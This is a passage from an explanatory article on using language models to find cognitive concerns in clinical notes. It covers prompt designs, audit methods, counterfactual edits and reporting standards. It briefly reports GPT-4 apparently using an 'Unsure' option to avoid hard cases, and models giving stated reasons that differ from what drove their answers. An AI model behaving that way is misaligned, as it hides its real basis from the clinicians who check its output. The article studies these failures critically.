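The revision reduced the number of patients falsely flagged from about 69 to 41 and increased the number missed from two to three. But when the researchers re-read the 41 notes, they found that the model had been right and the human reviewer wrong in 35 of them. Counting those as correct would raise the revised prompt's positive predictive value from 52 to 93 percent. The researchers did not report a similar check of the flags that the revision removed. Some of those may also have been right, which would mean that the stricter prompt lost real cases.

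There are other reasons for caution. XP3 missed many patients at Mass General Brigham, and the warning in the drug-use experiment helped about as much in non-drinkers' notes as in drinkers' notes.

How much information the rule discards depends on the risk factor. Among the patients with normal tests studied by Wang and colleagues, 89 percent of those with a documented concern had hypertension, compared with 82 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so ignoring hypertension discards almost no information. For Parkinson's disease the ratio is about 6. The type of test also matters, since a concern was on record for 10 percent of patients whose first test was a Mini-Cog and for 63 percent of those who first took the longer MoCA, probably because doctors choose the longer test when they are worried. Models identified the concerns, so these ratios may partly reflect the models'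 own use of such clues.

None of these clues is a recorded sign, so a prompt for chart review should still exclude them. A hospital that wants to find impaired patients can use diagnoses and test orders separately.

An exclusion rule can also be too broad. Bai and colleagues found that their model sometimes treated blood pressure values as signs of disease, so they told it to ignore examination findings that contained numbers. In dementia screening, the same rule would remove normal results such as "Mini-Cog 5/5", but it would also remove "Mini-Cog 1/5", which suggests cognitive impairment.

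### Requiring a documented finding

> Answer yes only if the note states a symptom, an observation or an abnormal result that shows a decline. Do not infer one.

A requirement for positive evidence excludes even risk factors that nobody thought to list, such as poor hearing, whereas an exclusion rule has to name every bad reason for answering yes. The invented note contains nothing that meets the requirement for positive evidence.

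The measured benefit of these prompts is modest. When Bai and colleagues told the model to extract only what the note stated, precision rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and recall stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that more restrictive prompts improved Med42-v2-8B's precision but reduced its sensitivity, and did not fully stop it from overinterpreting and inventing information. A model can still meet a prompt's requirement for evidence by citing a symptom it invented.

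Models can also give a denial too much weight. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, warn that a model may let "denies suicidal ideation" override a description of self-harm in the same note. Their prompt allows a "no" only if the patient denies suicidal thoughts and the note describes no self-harm. A similar rule would stop the mother's denial in an early version of the invented case from overriding her daughter's report that she repeats questions.

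But read literally, this rule does not allow a "no" for a note about a sprained ankle that never mentions suicide, because the patient has not denied anything. On the 100 notes that Saha and Edgcomb used to develop their prompt, the model missed no cases and raised five false alarms. A language model wrote those notes, though, so they may have fewer gaps than real ones.

### Quoting before answering

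> Copy the exact words that show a decline, then answer. If there are no such words, do not answer yes.

Because a model writes its answer piece by piece, a quotation has to come before the verdict to influence it rather than just support it.

In the long-term-care study, GPT-4 Turbo gave its verdict first and then the quotation. The researchers checked 117 of its explanations, including 67 for notes on which the model and the human reviewers had disagreed, and found every quotation accurate. Accurate quoting evidently did not prevent the false positives.

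Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, explain why checking that the quoted words are in the note is not enough. They used Llama 3.1 8B to look for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer, and for a family history of it, in 578 notes about adults under 50. The model had to support each yes with words from the note. A checking step then flagged 367 of the 4,033 answers as doubtful. Of these, 222 had evidence that did not properly support the answer, and at most 67 had a quotation that was weak, missing or absent from the note. In one case, the model reported abdominal pain, but the sentence it accurately quoted was about rectal bleeding.

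For the invented note, a model could quote "Denies memory problems" or "Mini-Cog 5/5" and still answer yes. A program that only checked whether the quoted words appear in the note would approve the answer, though a person would see the mistake immediately. None of these studies compared the same prompt with and without a quotation, or with the quotation before and after the verdict, so the size of any benefit from quoting is unknown.

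### Allowing "not documented"

> Answer "yes", "no" if the note contains a denial or a normal result and no sign of decline, or "not documented" if it contains no information about the patient's cognition.

A third answer lets the model distinguish the invented patient, who denies memory problems and has a normal test, from a patient whose cognition nobody has mentioned.

Models have difficulty distinguishing a condition that is ruled out from one that isn't mentioned, as GPT-5.4 did with hospital discharge summaries. Some tasks don't require this distinction. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, researchers screening radiology reports for conditions such as stroke only wanted to exclude patients with a recorded condition, so they offered the model two answers, "yes" and "no/not mentioned". Accuracy on 471 reports was between 96.6 and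 99.2 percent, depending on the condition.

A model can also use a third answer to avoid hard cases, as GPT-4 apparently did with "Unsure" in the picture-description experiment in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. "Not documented" is safer wording because a person can check it against the note, whereas "Unsure" describes the model's confidence, which is much harder to check.

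A prompt can also ask for a graded score. Saha and Edgcomb had models rate the evidence from −3 (strongly against) to 3 (strongly for), then chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on their development notes. A hospital that considers missed cases worse than false alarms can lower the cut-off without rewriting the prompt.

### Listing the findings before judging them

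> List every statement about memory, thinking, dementia or cognitive tests. For each, give the person it concerns and whether it is present, absent, possible, past or hypothetical.

A separate request then asks for the verdict and supplies only this list. For the invented note, the list would be:

| Words in the note | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Mother had dementia" | Mother | Present in someone else |
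| "Denies memory problems" | Patient | Absent |
| "Mini-Cog 5/5" | Patient | Normal result |

Separating the steps keeps the patient's age and hypertension off the list, so they can't influence the verdict. With only a warning, the model would still see them and have to ignore them. The mother's dementia is still on the list, but it is now labeled as hers.

The largest gain in Bai and colleagues' experiment came with the version that split the task. Precision rose from 0.57 to 0.80 and recall from 0.86 to 0.94. That version also contained a definition of symptoms and signs from the US National Cancer Institute and the rule about numbers, so the split may not explain all of the gain. The filter then deleted any output that contained words such as "no", "normal", "implied" or "possible". In dementia screening, it would also delete "possible mild cognitive impairment".

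The results were worse on 500 new notes. With the symptoms from all the notes pooled, Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.86. The newer gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.89 and 0.87 with the same instructions, so the choice of model greatly affected precision. All 93 development notes had described symptoms, but only 69 of the new notes contained a heart or breathing symptom. In those 69, Llama's precision averaged 0.89, which suggests that most of its false alarms came from notes without these symptoms. A prompt for dementia screening should therefore be developed on plenty of notes from healthy patients.

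Hooman and colleagues tested a different way of dividing the work. Llama 3.1 8B first gave an answer for each symptom, with its quotation and assertion status. A checking step then compared each answer with the full note and sent doubtful answers to a correction step, which could change them. The cycle ran up to five times.

| | First answers | After checking and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.764 | 0.849 |
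| Recall | 0.705 | 0.702 |
| False positives (calculated from these rates) | about 153 | about 88 |

The process corrected 98 wrong answers, made 35 right answers wrong, and left 61 for a person to decide. The gain must come from the checking and correction because the first answers were the same in both columns. This makes it better evidence than a comparison of two different prompts. However, a single clinician supplied the reference labels. A conventional rule-based program also reached a precision of 0.846, though it found fewer of the symptoms (recall 0.613).

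### A broad search followed by a strict one

A hospital can also use a permissive prompt to find candidates and a stricter one to confirm them. In the two-model search by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's check raised the positive predictive value from 64.7 to 93.5 percent and lowered sensitivity only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent. Most of the remaining false positives came from ambiguous mentions, often related to delirium or another acute illness. The search missed some indirect clues, such as a reference to a "memory unit", and some local abbreviations.

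The CT study applied the same idea with one model, a version of Llama 3 70B tuned for German. The researchers first used one broad question to reduce 210,761 clinical summaries to 17,932. They then asked three narrower questions, about dementia or mild cognitive impairment, structural brain disease and cognitive decline, which left 7,037 positive summaries. They excluded every patient with a positive summary.

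A manual check of 100 summaries gave a sensitivity of 96 percent, but that figure is misleading for the whole collection. Half of the checked summaries were positives, compared with about 3 percent of the collection. Only 25 came from the 192,829 that the broad question had discarded, and 2 of those 25 contained a relevant condition. If that rate held for all the discarded summaries, the broad question would have missed about 15,000, and the true sensitivity would be about 28 percent.

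A sample of 25 is too small to establish that figure. But even if only 1 percent of the discarded summaries contained a relevant condition, sensitivity would be about 76 percent. The share of patients missed is probably smaller, because one positive summary was enough to exclude a patient. Still, the discarded records need the most checking in a two-step search, because even a low error rate among them can mean more missed cases than the search finds, and the stricter second prompt is never applied to those records.

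### Writing criteria from labelled examples

Experts often find it easier to label examples than to write a complete rule. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) had a model write the rule from the labels. For each of 21 depression symptoms, they gave Gemma 3 27B up to 15 sentences that showed the symptom and an equal number that didn't. Some of the negative examples were deliberately difficult, such as sentences about a different symptom. The model wrote a short guideline with a central question, patterns that do and don't count as evidence, typical vocabulary and borderline cases. Smaller models then used the guideline to classify new sentences.

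For cognitive concerns, part of such a guideline might read:

> "Repeats questions" and "got lost on the way home" count as evidence, but "mother had dementia" and "Mini-Cog 5/5" do not. "Forgetful since starting the new tablets" is borderline but counts, even though the tablets may be the cause.

The researchers tested the method on sentences from Reddit. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, which did best with the guidelines. The F1 scores are averages weighted by how common each symptom was.

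| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Symptom name and definition | 0.267 |
| Definition and labelled examples in the prompt | 0.171 |
| Fine-tuning on the labelled examples | 0.242 |
| Definition and written guideline | 0.389 |

Guidelines gave the best result for six of the eight models. Putting the examples straight into the prompt was the worst approach for all eight. With Gemma 3 4B, it produced 1,708 false positives, compared with 421 for the definition alone. The model may have been matching superficial features of the examples, whereas a guideline states which features matter.

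These scores are still low, and the guideline for loss of energy failed completely because its vocabulary overlapped with that for tiredness. A guideline for cognitive concerns could overlap in the same way with depression or delirium, which also affect memory and attention. The rarest symptoms had too few examples to learn from. The larger model that wrote the guidelines may also account for part of the improvement, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. On a second set of posts about depression, the guidelines scored barely higher than a plain definition (0.598 against 0.594).

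### A complete prompt

The prompt below combines these methods. It is an untested example, and a hospital would have to check it on its own labelled notes before using it.

> Task: Report whether this note records a cognitive concern about the patient. Do not estimate the patient's risk of dementia.
>
> Definition: A cognitive concern is any sign of decline in memory, attention, language or reasoning beyond normal ageing.
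>
> Any one of these is enough for a yes:
> - a change or worry that the patient, a relative or a clinician reports
> - a clinician's observation of impaired thinking or memory
> - an abnormal result on a cognitive test
> - a diagnosis or stated suspicion of cognitive impairment or dementia, including an entry in the problem list
>
> These do not count:
> - age, family history, hypertension or any other risk factor
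> - the fact that someone ordered or gave a cognitive test
> - a normal test result or a denied symptom
> - advice about symptoms that might occur in future
>
> Conflicts: A denial by the patient, or a standard checklist line, does not cancel a concern reported elsewhere in the note.
>
> Step 1: Copy word for word every statement about memory, thinking, dementia or cognitive tests. For each, give the person it concerns and whether it is present, absent, possible, past or hypothetical. If a test score has no interpretation, give the test's range and usual cut-off.
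>
> Step 2: For each statement, write "counts" or "does not count" and name the rule that applies.
>
> Step 3: Answer "yes" if at least one statement about the patient counts. Answer "no" if none counts but the note contains a denial or a normal result. Otherwise answer "not documented".
>
> Note: [text of the note]

For the invented note, step 1 should yield the three statements in the earlier table, and step 2 should reject all of them, so the answer is no. If the note includes the daughter's remark about repeated questions, the answer should be yes despite the denial and the perfect score. For a note about a sprained ankle, the answer should be "not documented".

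When sent as a single request, this prompt leaves the patient's age visible while the model decides. Running step 1 separately and passing on only the list would prevent that, but each note would then need two requests, and anything missing from the list would be unavailable for the decision.

### What strict rules miss

Early decline may appear in a record only as "daughter worried about memory". This note doesn't describe a symptom, so a model told to require one will answer no. The illustrative prompt therefore tells the model to count a worry as evidence. It also includes problem-list entries, because the refined system at Mass General Brigham tended to miss them. Both choices will produce some false alarms, from anxious relatives and from old diagnoses that nobody has removed.

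Standard checklists involve a similar choice. Hooman and colleagues told their model to trust a clinician's narrative over a checklist denial when the two conflicted. Recall rose from 0.715 to 0.755, but precision fell from 0.706 to 0.625. Later changes to the prompt recovered the precision but lost the gain in recall.

Missed cases are also hard to recover afterwards. Hooman and colleagues re-examined 571 "no" answers that the model had been relatively uncertain about, 53 of which were missed findings. The re-examination recovered 5 of the 53 and added 35 false positives.

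A prompt that requires documented evidence will also miss patients whose symptoms nobody wrote down, even if the model reads every record correctly. In Wang and colleagues' data, patients in the most deprived neighbourhoods had 21 percent lower odds of a recorded concern than those in the least deprived, after adjustment for factors such as age, illness and number of notes. Earlier research links deprivation to a higher risk of dementia, so the difference may reflect fewer chances to raise a concern.

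More elaborate prompts cost more. In Hooman and colleagues' study, the typical note was 383 word-pieces long, but the typical prompt for the first step, which included rules and medical background, was 3,552. In the long-term-care study, a single request to GPT-4 Turbo cost 3 cents per note in 2024. At that price, one pass over the 605,177 notes in Wang and colleagues' study would cost about $18,000. Human review cost 63 to 83 cents per note, so even several requests per note could cost less than human review.

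### When rewording changes the answer

A prompt can also perform well in one wording and badly in another that means the same. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, from January 2026, measures this with a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased. The researchers, who work for the clinical data company Century Health, then built a program to reduce it. The program scores each prompt as follows:

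score = (weight₁ × accuracy) − (weight₂ × flip rate)

In each round, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program counts the flips. In a separate request, the program shows the model the unstable and incorrect cases and asks for better prompts. The best candidate replaces the current prompt if it scores higher.

The researchers compared this method, with equal weights, to one that aimed only for accuracy. They tested three models on three tasks: judging whether a chart could support a request, judging whether an answer about a chart was correct, and identifying the type of multiple sclerosis in a note, with "not documented" among the options. The table gives four of the nine model-task combinations.

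| Model and task | Accuracy-only prompt: accuracy / flip rate | Joint prompt: accuracy / flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, chart supports request | 63% / 31% | 53% / 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, answer is correct | 58% / 45% | 53% / 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, answer is correct | 68% / 9% | 65% / 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, type of multiple sclerosis | 83% / 7% | 84% / 8% |

The joint method lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations, but accuracy also fell in seven. The clearest example is Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers became very stable but were right only 53 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. A prompt that makes a model answer yes to everything has a flip rate of zero, so stability is worth little without accuracy. Each run used only 50 examples, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

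The high flip rates of the accuracy-only prompts matter more for hospitals. With GPT-OSS-20B, paraphrasing the instructions changed nearly half of the answers on one task. A hospital that changes a few phrases in a published prompt to suit its own notes therefore can't assume that the published sensitivity and specificity still apply.

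## Tests and measures that expose the error

Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and a model can score well on it while often making this error. If 5 percent of patients have a cognitive concern, a program that always answers no is 95 percent accurate. When many people in the sample are sick, a model that answers yes too often can also score well. In the picture-description experiment in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, Bard was the most accurate of three chatbots from 2023, at 54 percent, against 52 percent for GPT-3.5 and 38 percent for GPT-4. But Bard correctly identified only 28 or 11 percent of the healthy speakers, depending on the prompt. It ranked first because about half the speakers had Alzheimer's disease and it correctly identified most of them.

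Scores made up of many criteria can hide serious errors too. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) tested three leading models on five difficult cases, using criteria that clinicians wrote and weighted by importance. The models met 32 to 42 percent of the most critical criteria but nearly all of those on style and following instructions. Five cases are too few to show how common such failures are, but an unweighted count of criteria met would have made these models look much better than they were.

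### Four groups of patients without the disease

A more revealing test divides the patients whose notes record no concern by whether those notes mention a risk factor or a normal result. In this invented example, the test set has 900 patients with no recorded concern and 100 with one, and the model flags 90 of the 100.

| Patients with no recorded concern | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
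|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a risk factor nor a screening result | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Risk factor only | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Normal screening result only | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Both | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| All | 900 | 63 | 7% |

The model's accuracy and specificity are both 93 percent, but it flags 40 percent of the patients who resemble the invented 78-year-old. In a clinic for older people where 80 percent of the healthy patients had both a risk factor and a normal result, and the rest had only a risk factor, the same model would flag 34 percent of the healthy patients.

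Comparing the groups also helps identify the cause of the false alarms. A risk factor alone adds 9 percentage points to the base rate of 1 percent, and a normal result alone adds 4. If the two effects added up, the rate for patients with both would be 14 percent. The actual rate is 40 percent, which suggests that the model is reacting to the combination. If the rate were 20 percent in all four groups, neither would explain the false alarms, and invented symptoms would be a more likely cause.

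Real patients are harder to divide into these groups. Everyone in the study by Wang and colleagues had a normal cognitive test, so that cohort could supply only the two groups with a normal result. Everyone was also at least 65, so all the patients share the strongest risk factor, age. If hypertension were used as the risk factor instead, about 2,400 patients would have a normal result and no risk factor. Models produced the study's labels, so people would have to check them first.

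Patients with risk factors probably also have more notes, which gives a model more chances to flag them if one flagged note is enough to flag the patient. Researchers can control for this by comparing one note per patient or matching patients on the number of notes. They can also take notes that have neither a risk factor nor a normal result and write three more versions of each, one with a risk factor, one with a normal result and one with both, so that every group contains the same patients.

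### Changing one thing in a note

A paired test compares two versions of a note that differ in one element. The table lists edits to the invented note for the question "Has anyone recorded a cognitive concern?" The right answer for the original note is no.

| Edit | Right answer afterwards | Result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Mother had dementia" | No | The model's yes becomes a no, so the family history was behind the yes |
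| Change the woman to a man | No | The answer changes with the patient's sex |
| Delete "Mini-Cog 5/5" | No | The model's yes becomes a no, so the test was behind the yes |
| Write "Mini-Cog 5/5 (normal)" | No | The model's yes becomes a no, so it had probably misread the score |
| Write "Mini-Cog 1/5" | Yes | The model's no stays a no, so it has missed an abnormal result |
| Change "Denies" to "Reports" | Yes | The model's no stays a no, so it has missed a symptom |

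An audit needs edits that should change the answer as well as edits that should not, because a model that always answers no would otherwise pass.

*MamaBench* (2026) tests models on maternal and child health cases that experts wrote and then edited as little as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the original case right and then repeats that diagnosis for the edited case. Some edits change a risk factor, which should change the answer because the model has to name the most likely disease. In chart review, the model has to report what clinicians observed, so the same kind of edit should leave its answer unchanged. Researchers therefore have to work out the right answer to each edited note from the exact question they are asking.

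The best edits leave the distracting material in place. In a pair of cases from *MedEinst* (2026), a long description of symptoms and a misleading family history stay the same, while one item in the patient's own history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein. A model that relies on the general impression of the case is likely to miss the change.

Researchers can also search for triggers they did not suspect. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) describes deleting one clause at a time from a patient's account and recording whether and how the diagnosis changes. On hospital notes, the method could show that a model is reacting to a drug name or a template line. But if the patient's age and family history are each enough to make the model diagnose the disease, deleting only one changes nothing, so researchers also need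 to delete them together.

### Edits that change too much

An edit meant to change one fact can easily change others. The prompt for an editing model in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) lists six operations: negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken and replace. It requires the rest of the case to stay exactly the same, with no details replaced by summaries such as "unremarkable".

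People should still check the edits. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 385 of the failures, the change was reasonable but did not make the new answer correct. The task was sometimes unfair because the researchers used the first alternative on the list as the target, and there may have been no small change that would make it correct.

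Even a careful edit can make a note implausible. A note that says "Mini-Cog 1/5" and then "return in one year" is odd, because most doctors would act on such a score. Rewriting the follow-up plan makes the note more natural, but then both the score and the plan have changed. Changing the patient's sex means changing every pronoun, and it makes no sense in a note about a pregnancy.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had this problem in the other part of their audit, from September 2026. They added a sentence opening about a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman to the start of each of 150 exam questions and compared the answers with those to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3 percent. But the program that added the openings used an age of 45 when it did not find one in the question. One opening introduces a 45-year-old white man, but the rest of the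 sentence is about a 25-year-old woman. Another adds a patient to a question about the statistics of a research study. The researchers concede that the audit is a stress test and does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

The figures for single models range from 16.0 percent for MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, to 59.3 percent for OpenBioLLM 8B. They average 36 percent, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall 20.3 percent. They may be the share of questions on which at least one of the six openings changed the answer. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the explanations contained stereotypes, and no clinician checked its judgements.

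### How often the answer would have changed anyway

The larger problem with such audits is that models change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's sex in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. It changed its answer in 14.1 percent when they reworded one sentence without changing the sex, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of bias.

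A recommended test compares each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text, because longer rewordings change more of a model's answers. When asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when a paraphrase altered 60 percent.

They used this comparison to re-examine an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' sex and to writing style. They ran 120 statistical tests on 100 cases, covering three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. Only 5 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and none of these involved the patient's sex. All 5 involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really".

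Running the unedited note several times measures the model's random variation, but not its reaction to new wording. In the same data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases.

A test this strict could miss real effects, so the researchers checked it with an edit that should change the model's answer. They switched the patient's sex and asked whether the patient was male. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87 percent of cases and the 70B model in 96 percent, far more than after a paraphrase. Making patients one year older and asking the same question had almost no effect. An audit of cognitive concerns could use "Mini-Cog 1/5" as the edit that should change the answer and a change of age from 78 to 79 as the edit that should not.

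A test can miss a real effect. The medical tests were small, and paraphrasing a case may accidentally change its meaning. Both make an effect harder to detect. Counting changed answers also misses shifts too small to turn a yes into a no. When Yang and colleagues switched the sex in short biographies, Qwen3-32B almost never changed its answer about whether the person was a professor or a nurse, but its internal scores moved consistently towards "nurse" for women. Users of many closed models can't see these scores.

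Researchers can still count how many changes go in each direction. Suppose they delete the family history from 200 invented notes and, separately, reword a phrase of the same length in each.

| Edit | Yes became no | No became yes | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the family history | 24 | 6 | 30 (15%) |
| Reword another phrase | 12 | 11 | 23 (12%) |

Rewording the note and deleting the family history change a similar number of answers, but rewording moves answers in both directions about equally, while deletion mostly changes yes to no. If deletion had no systematic effect, a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 tries. The deletion experiment on drug-use notes also captured direction, because it compared false positive rates before and after, but it had no paraphrase for comparison.

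### Reading the model's reasons

A quicker way to sort false positives is to ask the model for its reasons and read them. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (Yadav, Maughan and Subbian, 2025) examined how sound such reasons are in phenotyping, the sorting of patients by condition or treatment using their records. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Phi-4 14B to classify intensive care patients by the type and order of breathing support they received.

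The researchers read 100 responses from each model for each prompt and looked for conclusions that did not follow, such as concluding that a patient was on a ventilator that requires a breathing tube because the patient had no breathing tube. They also looked for unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps do not match how the model seems to have reached its answer. For instance, a model might make a mistake in one step and later correct it without comment. All three models made both kinds of error, and illogical conclusions were generally more common. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 only for a final answer, 30 of its responses contained an illogical conclusion, 6 contained a silent correction and 5 contained an unjustified shortcut.

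Yadav and colleagues searched for unfaithful reasoning only in correct answers, so a correct label does not guarantee sound reasoning. They also added a hint that named a wrong category. The hint usually lowered accuracy for Mistral Small and Phi-4, but it hardly ever shifted their answers towards that category. The researchers conclude that reading responses is not enough to explain why errors occur. All three models tested are small by current standards, so the error rates may not apply to newer ones.

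The reason a model gives for an answer may not be the real one, because the model generates it as further text that only has to be a plausible continuation. A model may answer yes because the patient is 78 and then cite the Mini-Cog, a cognitive test, because it sounds like a better reason than age. Researchers can check whether a risk factor caused the error by deleting it from notes that the model wrongly flagged and running the model again.

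| | The yes becomes a no | The yes remains |
|---|---|---|
| The reason mentions the risk factor | The reason is probably accurate | The reason is inaccurate, or something else in the note is also enough for a yes |
| The reason does not mention the risk factor | The model used the risk factor without mentioning it | There is no sign that the risk factor mattered |

### Scoring the use of negative evidence

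Two rubrics from 2026 score whether a model's explanation gives proper weight to the evidence, including evidence against a disease. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, a test of online medical consultations, define a measure for negative findings such as "no chest pain". Clinicians list the negative findings in a case and the diagnoses that each one should affect. The score is

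negative evidence use = pairs of finding and diagnosis that the model uses correctly / all relevant pairs

In the invented note, "Denies memory problems" and "Mini-Cog 5/5" both count against dementia, so there are two pairs. A model that cites only the test result as evidence against dementia scores 0.5. A model that ignores the result and one that cites it as a sign of dementia both get no credit for it, so a study of this error would have to count those two failures separately.

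Qiao and colleagues also have another model grade each explanation on four points, including its use of negative evidence. The average grade was 0.65 for Qwen3-32B, 0.75 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro. They don't report the four scores separately. A model could ignore every negative finding and still score 0.75 by getting full marks on the other three points, so these averages can't show whether the models handle normal results well.

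*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores how a model revises its opinion when new evidence arrives, though it has no item specifically for negative evidence. A model gets the lowest of five marks if it doesn't revise its opinion or revises it in the wrong direction. It gets the highest if it revises in proportion to the evidence, without ignoring how common the disease is or counting related findings twice. This part of the rubric applies only when a case unfolds in stages. To use it on the invented note, a researcher could first show the model everything except the Mini-Cog result, ask for an opinion, and then add the result. A model that became more worried after reading "5/5" would get the lowest mark.

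The rubric also counts a plausible but undocumented symptom as an unsupported claim, so it covers invented findings. Nobody has yet tested whether two people using the rubric would give the same marks. Jiang and colleagues also stress that the rubric judges the explanation as written. To learn what produced the answer, they suggest changing or removing evidence and seeing whether the conclusion changes, as in the deletion test.

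### Small numbers and rare conditions

A model can seem perfect because the test was small. If it makes no false positives among n patients, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

XP3's perfect specificity at Mass General Brigham was measured on 23 patients, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. AP2 made no false positives among the 67 validation patients without a concern. If all 67 received a usable answer, its true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. A model would need to make no false positives among 72 patients to rule out a rate above 5 percent, and among 368 to rule out a rate above 1 percent.

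These numbers apply to each of the four groups separately. A study needs more patients to show that two groups differ. It needs about 140 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5 and 15 percent.

A flag's usefulness also depends on prevalence. With XP4, Tian and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97 in a group of patients, 33 percent of whom had a concern. The table applies these figures to populations where concerns are rarer.

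| Patients with a concern | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 33% | 92% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 1% | 19% |

The figures in the lower rows are uncertain because the specificity estimate comes from only 2 false positives among 67 patients. The true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10.4 percent. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from 26 to 91 percent, even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.70. Specificity may also be lower in a screening clinic, which has more healthy patients with both a risk factor and a normal test.

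### When the reference labels are wrong

All these measures depend on correct labels. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when a language model supplies the labels. It tests a perfect diagnostic program against imperfect labels for 10,000 simulated patients, 10 percent of whom have a disease.

Suppose the labels identify all 1,000 sick patients but have a specificity of 90 percent, so they also mark 900 healthy patients as sick. The perfect program correctly clears those 900, but each counts as a miss when compared with the labels. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53 percent. With a label specificity of 95 percent, it would be 69 percent. (The paper's abstract pairs 53 percent with a label specificity of 95 percent, but its results section and the arithmetic support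 90.) When the disease is common, false negatives among the labels distort the results more, and they lower the program's apparent specificity.

In the simulation's random trials, errors in the labels are independent of the program's errors. The error described here could easily break that independence. If the labelling model and the tested model both treat a mother's dementia as a sign of disease, they may wrongly flag the same 900 patients. The tested model would then seem to have perfect sensitivity and specificity, although only 53 percent of its flags were right. Labels for a test of this error should therefore come from people.

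Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the re-reading of notes from Johns Hopkins showed. In the four-group test, their mistakes can look like the error the test is meant to detect. Suppose reviewers overlook a recorded concern in 1 percent of the patients with neither element and 5 percent of those with both, perhaps because the latter have longer records. A perfect model would flag those patients and seem to have false positive rates of 1 and 5 percent. Before attributing false positives to the model, researchers should have someone re-read the flagged notes in every group and a random sample of the others, without knowing the model's answers. If the question is what the notes record, reviewers should see exactly the notes the model was given.

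### What a study should report

Readers need at least five things to judge whether a model makes this error and how often.

| Item | What to give | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers | Separate counts for patients with and without the condition | Whether the reported specificity leaves out the difficult patients |
| Notes per patient | The average and range for each of those two groups, and the rule for combining answers | Whether false alarms come from a high error rate or from many notes |
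| Prevalence | The share with the condition in the test set and where the hospital will use the model | How many flags will be right in practice |
| Error types | Counts of false positives from risk factors, from misread normal or denied findings, and from invented symptoms | Whether a new prompt has fixed this error or a different one |
| Held-out set | Results for patients whom nobody used to develop the prompt | Whether the prompt works on new patients |

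Tian and colleagues report much of this, including the prevalence, the number of notes in each set and results on separate patients, but they do not count the error types.

A held-out set must have no patients in common with the development data, even if the notes are different, because clinicians copy text from one visit to the next. It also stops being held out once researchers use it to choose between prompts. If they test ten prompts on the same 100 patients and publish the best score, some of that score is luck, and they need to test the chosen prompt on new patients to find out how much.
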